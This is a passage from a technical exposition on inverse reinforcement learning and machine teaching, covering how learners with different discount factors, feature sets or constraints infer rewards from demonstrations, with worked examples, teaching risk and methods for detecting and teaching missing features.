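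The person in this example is naive, meaning that they do not foresee their own change of mind. A sophisticated person with the same preferences knows that they would stop at the second shop. They therefore compare a doughnut in four steps, worth 1.2, with one in three steps, worth 1.5, and go to the nearer shop. A constant discount factor does fit this behaviour, but the learner may then wrongly conclude that the person prefers doughnuts to the café. The person went to the nearer shop only because they did not trust themselves to reach the café.

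Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) designed a learner that uses Bayesian inference to estimate what a person wants together with how they discount, whether they foresee their own changes of mind and whether they hold false beliefs about the world. If someone passes one doughnut shop and takes a detour to an identical one, the learner can treat this as evidence of temptation instead of a preference for the second shop's doughnuts.

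Even a learner that knows how the demonstrator discounts cannot determine the reward from behaviour alone, as the result on non-exponential discounting in the previous section shows. The learner needs other evidence, or an assumption about which rewards are plausible, to help the person reach the café consistently.

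## Different features that express the same rewards

Two learners with the same transitions and discount factor may still describe states differently. One might record temperature in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. If each also has a constant feature, their features have the same span, so each learner can write any reward that the other can write as a weighted sum of features, using different weights.

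Let Φ_A and Φ_B be the two learners' feature matrices, and suppose neither learner has a redundant feature, meaning one that is a weighted sum of its others. If the spans are equal, each of A's features is a weighted sum of B's, so

Φ_A = Φ_B M

for some invertible matrix M. For any weights w_A, it follows that

r = Φ_A w_A = Φ_B(M w_A).

Learner B therefore expresses the same reward with weights w_B = M w_A. The value equation v = r + γPv contains the reward but not the weights, so both learners compute the same values and optimal policy.

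In the five-state example, suppose learner A has one feature that is 1 only in state 3 and another that is 1 only in state 5. Learner B's first feature is 1 in both of these states, and its second is 1 only in state 5. A's first feature equals B's first minus B's second, and their second features are identical, so the rows of M are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). For the target reward r* = (0, 0, 1, 0, 2), the weights are

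w_A = (1, 2) and w_B = (1, −1 + 2) = (1, 1).

At γ = 0.9, both learners value state 1 at 16.2 and take action a there. But the weights have meaning only together with the features. If someone copied A's weights into B, B would compute a reward of 3 in state 5. At γ = 0.4, it would then take action a in state 1, where action b is optimal under r*.

### Projecting onto the same span

Melo and Lopes's learner first solves for the values v and reads off a reward for each state. If it stores rewards as weighted sums of features, it then has to replace this reward with one in its span, and they suggest the closest one, with the smallest sum of squared errors. For learner A, the matrix that finds it is

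Proj_A = Φ_A(Φ_AᵀΦ_A)⁻¹Φ_Aᵀ.

Substituting Φ_B M for Φ_A gives

Proj_A = Φ_B M M⁻¹(Φ_BᵀΦ_B)⁻¹(Mᵀ)⁻¹MᵀΦ_Bᵀ = Φ_B(Φ_BᵀΦ_B)⁻¹Φ_Bᵀ = Proj_B.

M cancels because the closest reward in a set does not depend on how a learner labels the rewards. These two learners therefore end up with the same reward after any demonstration, even an incomplete one, unlike learners with different discount factors.

Lopes and Melo claimed in 2019 that different features do "not create any problem" if both sets allow the learners to learn the correct reward. They argued that the learners then have the same optimal policy and differ only in their weights.

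This assumption must require more than r* lying in the span. Both learners above can express r* exactly. After seeing (1, a) and (2, b), with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, they first recover the reward (1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 1), as in the first section. Projecting it onto their span gives (0, 0, 0.9, 0, 1). States 2 and 3 are now both worth 9, so both learners choose at random in state 1. With ε = 0.5, the projected reward in state 3 is 0.95, and both learners take b in state 1, contrary to the demonstration. Because their spans are equal, the learners agree, but on the wrong policy. Melo and Lopes's 2021 article avoids this by assuming that every learner's features span all possible rewards, so the projection changes nothing.

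### When units change the inferred reward

The projection argument also relies on this learner choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstration *before* it uses its features, so the features cannot influence the choice. Many other IRL methods search over the weights directly, so the result can depend on which features the learner uses to express the reward.

Suppose two items, x and y, have unknown rewards r_x and r_y, and a demonstrator takes both together instead of a known reward of 1. This implies that

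r_x + r_y ≥ 1.

Many pairs of rewards satisfy this, and each learner picks the pair that gives it the smallest sum of squared weights. Learner A has indicator features, which are 1 when an item is present and 0 otherwise, so its weights are the rewards themselves. It therefore minimises r_x² + r_y² and arrives at (0.5, 0.5).

Learner B is identical except that its feature for x is 2 when x is present. A weight of u on this feature gives r_x = 2u, so B minimises u² + r_y² subject to 2u + r_y ≥ 1. Weight on x now produces twice as much reward as the same weight on y. The solution is u = 0.4 and r_y = 0.2, which gives the rewards (0.8, 0.2).

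If each learner can then choose between y alone and a known reward of 0.3, A chooses y and B chooses the 0.3. They differ even though their features have the same span, they have seen the same demonstration, and the rewards they inferred both fit it.

In general, B picks the reward for which M w_A is shortest, while A picks the one for which w_A is shortest. The two rules always agree only if M rotates or reflects the weights, with or without scaling them all by the same factor. Doubling only one feature rescales the weights unevenly, so A and B can pick different rewards.

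This problem is milder than a conflict between discount factors. The demonstration rules out the same rewards for both learners, and they differ only in which of the remaining rewards they choose. They also have the same optimal policy under r*, so the teacher can still use a complete demonstration if needed. If y's true reward is 0.5, one more example is enough, in which the demonstrator takes y instead of 0.3. If the learners infer from this that r_y ≥ 0.35, allowing a margin of 0.05, B moves to (0.65, 0.35) and takes y, while A stays at (0.5, 0.5). The teacher can still give both learners the same lesson, though it is now twice as long.

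### Which methods depend on the coordinates

The table gives the rewards (r_x, r_y) that the same two learners infer from the original example under different rules.

| How the learner chooses | A, plain features | B, x feature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | any split of 1 | (1, 0) |
| Most probable weights under a standard normal prior | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
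| Gradient steps from zero until r_x + r_y = 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Smallest sum of squared rewards | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Only the last rule gives both learners the same answer, because it refers to the rewards themselves.

Among weight vectors of length at most 1, Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method chooses the one under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. If the only other policy collects neither item, the best weights are proportional to the expert's feature totals, which are in the ratio 1:1 for A and 2:1 for B. B's weight for x is then multiplied by the doubled feature, so B's rewards are in the ratio 4:1, as in the first row.

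Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of near-expert performance also depends on how the features are scaled. Their algorithm stops when the learner's feature totals are within ε of the expert's. If the true weights have length at most 1, the loss is then at most ε. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, call this condition on the weights a hidden assumption that the learner knows the correct scale of the features.

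A theorem in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) shows how much the scale of the learner's features can matter. It treats the learner's features as a matrix applied to the teacher's, and assumes that the true weights on the teacher's features have length 1. If the matrix is invertible and the learner matches the teacher to within ε in its own units, the learner's loss in true reward is less than ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. The scale makes no difference if the match is exact. But for a learner that records one feature at a hundredth of its true size, σ is 0.01, so it can match the teacher to within 0.01 in its own units and still lose almost 1 in true reward.

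A penalty that favours sparse rewards depends on the features used to express the reward if it applies to the feature weights, but not if it applies to the rewards of individual states. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats rewards listed state by state separately from rewards that are linear in features. In the state-by-state version, the penalty encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Two learners that use this penalty get the same result, whatever features they later use to store it. For the linear version, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list a bound on the norm of the feature weights, which does depend on the features. If the learner penalises the sum of absolute weights, even rotating the features can matter, because a reward with one non-zero weight may need several after the rotation.

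Bayesian learners express their preferences among rewards as prior probabilities. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) combines prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that most earlier IRL algorithms fit a Bayesian framework in which the learner picks the most probable reward. A preference for small weights therefore amounts to a belief about which rewards are likely. With a standard normal prior on its weights, A expects r_x and r_y to be of similar size, while B expects r_x to be about twice the size of r_y. To start from the same beliefs as A, B should halve the standard deviation of its prior for the x weight, and it would then infer (0.5, 0.5) too.

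Early stopping has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. A learner that starts with zero weights and follows the gradient of r_x + r_y raises each weight in proportion to its feature. B's weight on x rises twice as fast as its weight on y, so r_x rises four times as fast as r_y. When r_x + r_y reaches 1, B's rewards are (0.8, 0.2).

Neu and Szepesvári avoid this with natural gradients, which measure the size of a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights. If the steps are small enough, the learner passes through the same sequence of policies whatever coordinates it uses. They tested this on 100-cell grids with five features. They transformed the features with random invertible matrices, so the true reward stayed in the features' span. They compared natural gradients with plain gradients, RPROP (a gradient method that adapts its step sizes) and Abbeel and Ng's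 max-margin method. They measured error as the squared difference between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's, weighted by how often the expert visits each state.

| Method | Mean error, original features | Mean error, transformed features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.0051 | 0 |
| RPROP | 0.0130 | 0.0110 |
| Plain gradient | 0.0011 | 0.0256 |
| Max margin | 0.0473 | 0.0702 |

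The plain gradient's error rose more than twentyfold, although Neu and Szepesvári report that it eventually converged to good solutions. They also conclude that max margin does much worse with the transformed features, but its average error rose by only 0.023, which is weak evidence given a standard deviation of 0.148 with the original features. The natural gradient's error fell, which the transformation should not cause, so some of the variation in the table must have other sources.

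### Likelihood without a penalty

A learner can avoid the problem by judging weights only by how well the resulting rewards explain the behaviour. In the maximum-entropy model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of a path in a deterministic task is proportional to e raised to the path's total reward. Each path has the same reward under weights w_A for learner A as under M w_A for learner B, so its probability is also the same. The likelihood is highest when the learner's expected feature totals match the demonstrated ones. Since M is invertible, the totals match in one set of features exactly when they match in the other.

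That is true of the likelihood alone, but the optimisation algorithm in Ziebart and colleagues' experiment also had an effect similar to a penalty on the sum of absolute weights. They inferred the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh using 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind. If they had recorded distances in kilometres, the likelihood would have favoured the same routes, but the algorithm's effect could have changed how much distance counted relative to turns. They also point out that uncertainty about the demonstrated feature totals leads to a penalty of the same type.

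Even the pure likelihood does not always determine a unique reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, in a maximum-entropy model, adding potential-based shaping to the reward does not change the likelihood. The learner therefore needs a further rule to choose among rewards that fit equally well. Two learners whose features have the same span will choose the same reward if the rule refers to rewards or values, but may choose different ones if it refers to weights. This difference shows only when the learners use their rewards in a new environment.

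### States outside the lesson

The relation Φ_A = Φ_B M has one row for each state, so features that are equivalent on some states may not be equivalent on others. Suppose the states are numbered, and a teacher conveys the exact rewards of states 1 and 2. Learner A uses the constant 1 and x as features, where x is the state's number, and learner B uses the constant 1 and x². Either pair of features can express any rewards on these two states.

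If the rewards are 1 and 2, A infers r = x. B solves a + b = 1 and a + 4b = 2, and infers r = ⅔ + x²/3. Both are exactly right about states 1 and 2. For state 3, A predicts a reward of 3, and B predicts ⅔ + 3 ≈ 3.67. If they can choose between state 3 and a known reward of 3.5, A takes the known reward and B goes to state 3.

Neither learner used a penalty or a prior here, and neither had a choice of weights. They disagree because x equals ⅔ + x²/3 when x is 1 or 2 but not when x is 3. Over all three states, their features have different spans, so the projection argument no longer applies. A teacher who relies on equal spans has to check them on every state the learners might later meet, including states in other environments.

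### The cost of expressing every reward

Melo and Lopes's assumption that the features span all possible rewards removes this difficulty if it covers all of those states. But a reward function on n states consists of n separate numbers, so a learner needs n independent features to express every possible reward function, and therefore as many weights as there are states.

Features are useful largely because they rule out rewards. In one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments, a grid of 128 by 128 cells is divided into 64 square regions, each with its own reward and its own feature. A learner that works out the reward of one cell also knows the rewards of the other 255 cells in that region. Expressing every possible reward on this grid would take 16,384 features, one for each cell.

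Abbeel and Ng also give a number of demonstrated trajectories sufficient for near-expert performance. It grows in proportion to k log(2k/δ), where k is the number of features and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, going from 64 features to 16,384 multiplies this number by about 440. The bound is conservative, and Ziebart and colleagues mention bounds on the error in the feature totals that depend only on the logarithm of the number of features.

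The number of features needed to express every reward grows quickly, even in small tasks. In Melo and Lopes's simulated toothbrushing task, four yes-or-no facts describe a state: whether the person is holding the toothpaste, whether they are holding the brush, whether there is paste on the brush and whether their teeth are clean. A reward that is linear in these facts and a constant has only five weights, and it cannot give an extra bonus for holding the brush and the toothpaste together. Four facts allow up to 16 states, and to express every reward on 16 states, the learner also needs a feature for each combination of two or more facts, which makes 16 features in all. With ten yes-or-no facts, it would need 1,024 features.

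With so many features, what a learner infers about a state outside the lesson depends entirely on its rule for choosing among rewards. In the earlier example with three numbered states, suppose one learner has the features 1, x and x², and another has a separate indicator for each state. Both can now express every reward, so their features have equal spans over the three states. The teacher again conveys rewards of 1 and 2 for the first two states, and both learners pick the smallest weights that fit. The first predicts a reward of about 3.43 for state 3, and the second predicts 0. Melo and Lopes's learner would not have this problem because, before using its features, it gives the highest permitted reward to any state that the demonstration leaves unrestricted.

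## Features that express different sets of rewards

If two learners' features have different spans, one learner can express rewards that the other cannot. The target reward r* still gives them the same optimal policy as long as they share their transitions and discount factor. The teacher therefore has to check whether each learner's span contains r*, or at least a policy-equivalent reward.

### When every learner can express the target reward

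Suppose two learners with γ = 0.9 share the five-state task. One has a single feature equal to r*, so it can express only rewards that are multiples of (0, 0, 1, 0, 2). The other has separate features for states 3 and 5. Each learner searches for feature weights that make the demonstrated actions strictly best.

The one-feature learner needs only the pair (2, b), which implies that the learner's weight is positive, and every positive multiple of r* has the right optimal policy. For the two-feature learner, (2, b) implies only that r(5) is positive, and r(3) could still be a hundred times larger, so it also needs (1, a), which implies 9r(5) > 10r(3). Teaching the learners separately takes efforts of 0.2 and 0.4, respectively.

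The teacher can show both pairs to both learners, because (1, a) is redundant for the one-feature learner but not misleading. More generally, each correct pair gives an inequality that r* satisfies, so if r* is in every learner's span, no correct pair can rule it out for any learner. If r* also has no ties between actions with different outcomes, a complete demonstration gives every learner the right policy.

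The argument assumes that the learners look for a reward within the span of their features. It does not apply to Melo and Lopes's learner, because projecting the reward onto the span afterwards can undo what the learner learned from (1, a), as the previous section showed. The teacher then has no other useful demonstration to give, since the other states offer no choice of action.

### When a learner cannot express the right behaviour

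Suppose a learner has one feature, which is 1 in both state 3 and state 5, so its rewards have the form (0, 0, w, 0, w). The pair (2, b) requires w to be positive, but the pair (1, a) requires 9w > 10w, which holds only if w is negative. No weight fits both pairs, so a teacher cannot teach this learner the optimal policy, even when it is the only learner.

The teacher can still limit the damage by leaving out a correct example. After seeing only (2, b), the learner chooses a positive w. It then takes b in both states, which is right in state 2 but earns 9 instead of 16.2 in state 1.

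In Fact 3, Melo and Lopes give an example with two learners and five states, s₀ to s₄. Learner A has one feature that is 1 in s₁ and s₄ and another that is 1 in s₂ and s₃. Learner B's features group s₁ with s₃ and s₂ with s₄. The teacher shows the single pair (s₁, a₁), with Rmax = 1. Both learners solve the same program and find the same reward for each state, but each projects these rewards onto the span of its own features. Since each feature covers two states, the projection averages the rewards of those states. Neither learner has a feature for s₀, so the reward for s₀ becomes 0.

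| State | Reward before projection | Learner A's reward | Learner B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s₂ | 1 − ε | 1 − ε/2 | 1 − ε/2 |
| s₃ | 1 | 1 − ε/2 | 1 |
| s₄ | 1 | 1 | 1 − ε/2 |

Both learners follow the demonstration in s₁ but take different actions in s₀. This happens, for example, when the agent can move from s₀ to either of two absorbing states, s₃ and s₄. In s₁, action a₁ keeps the agent in s₁, and a₂ moves it to s₂, which leads back to s₁. With these transitions, learner A goes from s₀ to s₄ and learner B goes to s₃.

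With these transitions, a longer demonstration does not help, although Melo and Lopes present this as a problem with incomplete demonstrations. A gives s₄ the same reward as s₁, and s₃ the same reward as s₂. If A prefers staying in s₁ to visiting s₂, it must also prefer s₄ to s₃. B must prefer s₃ to s₄ for the same reason. Whichever of s₃ and s₄ is better under r*, one of the learners cannot express the right policy. For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, if the teacher adds the move from s₀ to s₃ to the demonstration, A's projected reward is 0.975 in s₄ and 0.75 in s₃, so A still goes to s₄.

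Melo and Lopes acknowledge that teaching may fail even with a single learner if the learner's features do not span all rewards, so elsewhere they assume that the features do.

### Measuring what a learner's features miss

Haug and colleagues study these learners. As before, the true weights w* have length 1. The learner observes Aφ(s), where φ(s) lists the teacher's features of state s and A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. A can leave out features the learner lacks or blend several features into one, as in the example that combined states 3 and 5.

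Some changes in φ make no difference to Aφ. The directions of these changes form the kernel of A, and the learner cannot register anything that happens along them. The teaching risk is

ρ = max w*·v, over all v in the kernel of A with length at most 1.

Equivalently, ρ is the length of w* after projection onto the kernel. It is 0 if the learner can express r* exactly and 1 if all of w* lies in the kernel.

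The learner is assumed to match the teacher's feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method, but it can match only the totals that it observes. Let d be the difference between the teacher's and the learner's true feature totals, so that the gap in true reward is w*·d. Suppose that Ad, the difference that the learner can observe, is shorter than ε. Split d into two perpendicular parts:

- The part outside the kernel is shorter than ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector perpendicular to the kernel. Since w* has length 1, this part adds less than ε/σ to the gap.
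- The part inside the kernel is no longer than D, the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. Only the part of w* in the kernel affects it, and that part has length ρ, so it adds at most ρD.

This gives Haug and colleagues' Theorem 1:

gap < ε/σ + ρD.

In the previous section's case of ρ = 0, only the first term remains. The teacher can then show the optimal policy to a whole class if every learner can express r* and matches the demonstrated totals closely in its own features. The learners may follow different policies, but each earns nearly as much true reward as the teacher.

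The risk ρ depends on the teacher's units. If the true reward gives equal weight to x and y, and the learner observes only x, the risk is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the teacher then measures y in units a tenth as large, the numbers for y become ten times larger, so the weight on y falls to a tenth and the risk drops to about 0.10, even though the learner and the task are the same. The largest distance D grows to compensate, so a low risk is reassuring only if D is not too large.

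### Why the optimal policy can be a poor lesson

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, whose rewards are proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. The best policy is to move right and then alternate between cells 4 and 5.

The learner observes only whether it is in cell 3. A policy that goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2 visits cell 3 as often as the optimal policy does, so the learner cannot tell them apart. The teacher could instead show a policy that goes to cell 3 and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. The learner might confuse this with alternating between cells 2 and 3, but that mistake loses less reward. The table gives each policy's values at γ = 0.9, using the rewards above and averaging over starting cells.

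| Where the policy ends up | Discounted visits to cell 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 4 and 5 (optimal) | 0.54 | 6.20 |
| Cells 1 and 2 | 0.54 | −6.20 |
| Cells 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.09 |
| Cells 2 and 3 | 4.65 | −2.09 |

The learner's value can fall to −6.20 if the teacher shows the optimal policy, but only to −2.09 if the teacher shows the more cautious one. Showing the cautious policy is better only in the worst case. If the learner is equally likely to pick either policy in a pair, its average value is zero whichever policy the teacher shows.

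The learner observes only one feature, whose true weight is zero, so the teaching risk ρ is 1. With the weights scaled to length 1, the gap between the optimal policy and its mirror image is 7.85. The bound on this gap, ρ times the distance between the two policies' feature totals, is 8.30, which is close to the actual gap.

The teacher can reduce the risk by giving the learner more features. With a feature for cell 5, the part of w* that the learner misses has length √(1.5/2.5), so the risk falls to 0.77. Then adding a feature for cell 1 lowers the risk to √(0.5/2.5), or 0.45.

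### When a high teaching risk does no harm

In this example, the feature for cell 5 is enough for the learner to find the optimal policy. Only the optimal policy visits cell 5 as often as possible from every starting cell, so a learner that matches the visits to cell 5 exactly must follow that policy. The learner's loss is zero, even though the risk is 0.77 and the bound allows a loss of more than 6.4 in the scaled units.

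A learner with features for cells 3 and 5 is a counterexample to Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1. According to the proposition, if the teaching risk is above zero, the optimal policy for r* is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. But this learner can put a positive reward on cell 5 and none on cell 3, and that reward has the same optimal policy as r*.

The proof assumes that the set of all achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary, like a ball. At each boundary point, only one direction is perpendicular to the surface, so a policy there can be optimal for only one set of weights, up to scale. If the learner cannot express those weights, the policy looks suboptimal to the learner. But a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, and the totals of all other policies are averages of theirs, so the set is a polytope, with flat faces and corners. A policy at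 a corner can be optimal for a whole range of weights, and it looks optimal to the learner if the learner can express even one reward in that range.

So the proposition fails for the finite MDPs that Haug and colleagues consider. Their Theorem 2 does not need the smoothness assumption. It guarantees that the learner can express some reward, with weights of length 1, under which the optimal policy falls short of the best by at most

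D‖A‖ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. If A simply selects some of the features, ‖A‖ is 1. The bound is then 1.22D at a risk of 0.77 and 0.5D at 0.45. The theorem does not guarantee that the learner will find this reward.

A learner with a low teaching risk can also be unable to learn the optimal policy. In the five-state task, this is true of the learner with one feature for both state 3 and state 5, whose risk is only 0.32. The teaching risk measures how much of the reward's weight vector a learner misses, but whether that changes its behaviour depends on the choices in the MDP.

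In a new environment where a wall cuts off cell 5, the agent should alternate between cells 3 and 4. A learner that puts all the reward on cell 5 assigns the same reward to all the remaining cells. With features only for cells 3 and 5, it cannot express that cell 4 is better than cell 2.

### Choosing which features to teach

In Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGreedy, the teacher adds features as well as showing behaviour. Adding a feature could mean pointing out something a human learner had overlooked or installing another sensor on a robot. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that reduces the teaching risk most, and the learner then trains a new policy to match the demonstrated feature totals. The teacher has to choose from a fixed list, because otherwise it could give the learner r* as a feature and reduce the risk to zero at once.

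To test whether teaching risk predicts performance, Haug and colleagues used grids of 400 cells divided into 100 square blocks, each with its own feature and a random reward. They gave learners between 1 and 100 random features, drawing five sets for each number of features. Every learner then tried to match the feature totals of an optimal policy. Learners' performance varied less as the risk fell, but learners often performed well even when the risk was fairly large.

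The risk falls slowly as more features pointing in random directions are added. With k such features, the risk is about √(1 − k/100), which is about 0.71 for fifty features and 0.32 for ninety. This helps explain why Haug and colleagues found the bound too conservative.

At high teaching risk, learners with γ closer to 1 did better. Haug and colleagues explain that a patient learner only needs to recognise one good place, even if it is far away, while an impatient learner has to find a good place quickly. Arriving ten steps later reduces a destination's value by about 10% at γ = 0.99 and by 99.9% at γ = 0.5. Missing features may therefore matter less to patient learners, at least on grids with many rewarding places.

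In another experiment, learners started with five random features on a grid of 100 cells and 25 blocks. A few blocks had large positive or negative rewards, and the rest had rewards near zero. In most of 100 runs, TRGreedy first chose a feature for one of the two high-reward blocks or one of two obstacles.

Haug and colleagues also compared TRGreedy with choosing features at random and with simulating the learner with every available feature, then picking the one that leads to the best performance in the next round. They ran 100 experiments on grids with 400 cells, with 70 random teachable features and γ = 0.9. TRGreedy did significantly better than random choice and slightly worse than the simulation. But the simulation was much slower and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm, while TRGreedy requires the teacher to know only the true reward weights and which directions the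 learner's features miss.

### Learners with constraints of their own

Some learners can express the reward but will not follow every policy. *Learner-aware Teaching* gives the examples of a vegetarian whose robot teacher demonstrates roast chicken and an autopilot that prefers motorways for safety while its teacher demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route.

In the simplest version, the learner has hard constraints and chooses the permitted policy whose feature totals are closest to the demonstrated ones. This learner can earn much less than its constraints allow. Suppose stars are worth 1 each and pluses 0.9. The teacher demonstrates ten stars and no pluses, but the learner's constraints limit it to one star. If one star and no pluses is the closest permitted total, the learner earns only 1, because it ignores pluses when the demonstration contains none. If the teacher had demonstrated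 ten pluses instead, the learner could have earned 9.

The teacher should therefore demonstrate the best policy that the learner's constraints allow. If the constraints are linear, the teacher can find this policy with a linear program. The learner does at least as well as it would after seeing the unconstrained optimum, because the teacher could also demonstrate the policy the learner would have chosen in that case.

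The experiments also cover learners that can break their constraints for a penalty. Each grid had 100 cells and contained two stars, two pluses and two dots worth 0.2, with γ = 0.99. Green distractors were on or next to the stars, and yellow ones were one or two cells from the pluses. The five learners, L1 to L5, differed in which distractors they avoided. The table gives the average reward over ten random grids when learners put twice as much weight on their preferences as on matching the demonstration.

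| Learner | Distractors it avoids | Reward if the teacher ignores preferences | Reward if the teacher accounts for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | None | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| L2 | Green within 1 cell | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| L3 | Green within 2 cells, yellow in the same cell | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| L4 | As L3, and yellow 1 cell away | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| L5 | As L4, and yellow 2 cells away | 0.00 | 1.30 |

L2's reward of 7.20 is 0.9 times L1's reward, as one would expect if L2 collects pluses as efficiently as L1 collects stars. When the learners put ten times as much weight on matching the demonstration as on their preferences, the two kinds of teaching gave similar results.

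For a mixed class, these constraints resemble a difference in discount factors more than a difference in features, because the learners should do different things, with L1 collecting stars and L2 collecting pluses. Showing both learners a demonstration of stars leaves L2 with almost no reward, while showing both a demonstration of pluses would probably reduce L1's reward by only about a tenth.

If the teacher does not know the constraints, it has to watch how the learner responds. *Learner-aware Teaching* proposes two methods for learners with hard constraints:

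- The teacher rules out behaviour that the learner cannot permit. If the learner's feature totals differ from the demonstrated ones, they are the closest permitted totals, so nothing further in the direction of the demonstration is permitted. The teacher then demonstrates the best policy that it has not ruled out. When the learner matches the demonstration to within ε, its reward is within ε of the best it can achieve.
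- The teacher demonstrates feature totals slightly beyond the learner's current ones, in the direction that increases the true reward. The learner improves in every round, as long as the teacher can find a policy with such totals.

In tests with L2, both methods soon did nearly as well as a teacher who knew the constraints. They also did better than a teacher who ignored the constraints and a cautious one who assumed the learner had all of L5's constraints.

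### Detecting that a feature is missing

A teacher can choose a feature to add only if it knows what the learner's features leave out. When a person teaches a robot, the person may not know this, and the robot may not either. A robot that assumes its features are sufficient will interpret every demonstration as evidence about the features it has.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates how well its features explain a person's behaviour. The robot assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to e^(−βC), where C is the path's cost, a weighted sum of the robot's features. When β is high, the person nearly always chooses a path with the lowest cost. When β is zero, they choose at random. Most methods fix β in advance, but this robot infers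 it together with the weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the robot concludes that its features cannot explain the behaviour. The weight vector must have a fixed length for this to work, since doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose the robot's only feature is distance from the table, and a person can choose between paths at distances 0, 1 and 2. If the person chooses the path nearest the table, a high β and a preference for staying close to the table explain the choice well. But if they choose the middle path because it is the only one that avoids their body, that choice is most probable when β = 0, whether the robot assumes a preference for short or long distances. Even then, its probability is only ⅓.

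Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, the method assigned high confidence to the right weights for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the method assigned low confidence to all weights.

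The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with one the robot had. From a different starting position, some demonstrations meant to protect the participant's body also stayed far from the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Demonstrations that avoided the body but passed near the laptop produced low confidence, so more varied examples can reveal the problem.

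The five-cell example is an extreme case of such a correlation. A reward on cell 5 alone explains every action in the optimal policy, so a learner with features for cells 3 and 5 could be fully confident in that reward after seeing the policy. A learner can therefore be highly confident even when its features are incomplete.

Low confidence can at least prevent the robot from learning something false. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot changes its weights only as far as its features can explain the push. In one example, a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's only feature was distance from the table. With a fixed confidence β, the robot learned a false preference about the table and began to oscillate, whereas it learned much less from the pushes when it estimated β. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this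 work, also found that the robot learned less from irrelevant corrections, while relevant ones remained as useful as before. It concluded that a robot should ideally also identify the missing feature.

### Teaching a robot the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask the person for examples of the missing feature, rather than more demonstrations of the task, when its confidence is low. To teach distance from a laptop, for instance, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. This movement is a feature trace, a sequence of states in which the feature steadily decreases.

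A neural network learns the feature from comparisons between states. Within a trace, each earlier state should have a higher value than each later one. The starting states of all traces should have roughly equal values, and so should the final states. A few traces therefore provide a lot of data. Ten traces of 21 states each give 2,100 ordered pairs and 90 pairs whose values should be roughly equal. The training method allows for some mistakes because it treats the order of each pair as only probable.

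The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the correction it could not explain and uses that correction to update the weight. The robot learns from the traces what feature the person had in mind, and from the correction how the person wants that feature to affect its behaviour.

Unlike TRGreedy, this method does not need a list of available features, and the new feature can be a non-linear function of the robot's raw measurements. The person does not have to describe the feature in words or numbers, but if it does not go from fully present to absent along a trace, they can rate it from 0 to 10 at the start and end.

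Bobu and colleagues had an expert teach a robot arm with seven joints six features, including keeping a cup upright, staying away from a person and not passing between two objects. The expert recorded 20 traces for most features and 40 for the two hardest. The researchers measured the error in each learned feature on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from the traces. In experiments with the arm and a user study in simulation, the method needed less human input than deep IRL, which learns a reward directly from raw measurements and task demonstrations. The method's rewards also generalised better to new situations.

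The robot can still learn the wrong feature if its raw measurements are correlated. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train the network on positions and orientations together, so they used only one or the other for each feature, which requires someone to know in advance which kind matters. The traces also have to cover enough of the space, which is easy for distance from an object but harder for a feature such as slowing down near objects. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could train several networks on the same traces and ask for new traces from states where the networks disagree.

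## Choosing demonstrations for a mixed class

A teacher whose learners need different policies can give part of the lesson individually, or show everyone the same demonstration and accept some mistakes. Melo and Lopes propose an algorithm for each approach. SplitTeach starts with the examples that every learner needs and finishes with individual lessons. JointTeach searches for the single demonstration that reduces the class's performance least.

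### SplitTeach

For each learner i, the teacher computes the optimal policy under r* and a short demonstration Dᵢ that teaches that policy. The pairs that appear in every Dᵢ form the shared lesson. The teacher shows these once to the whole class and then gives each learner the rest of its own Dᵢ.

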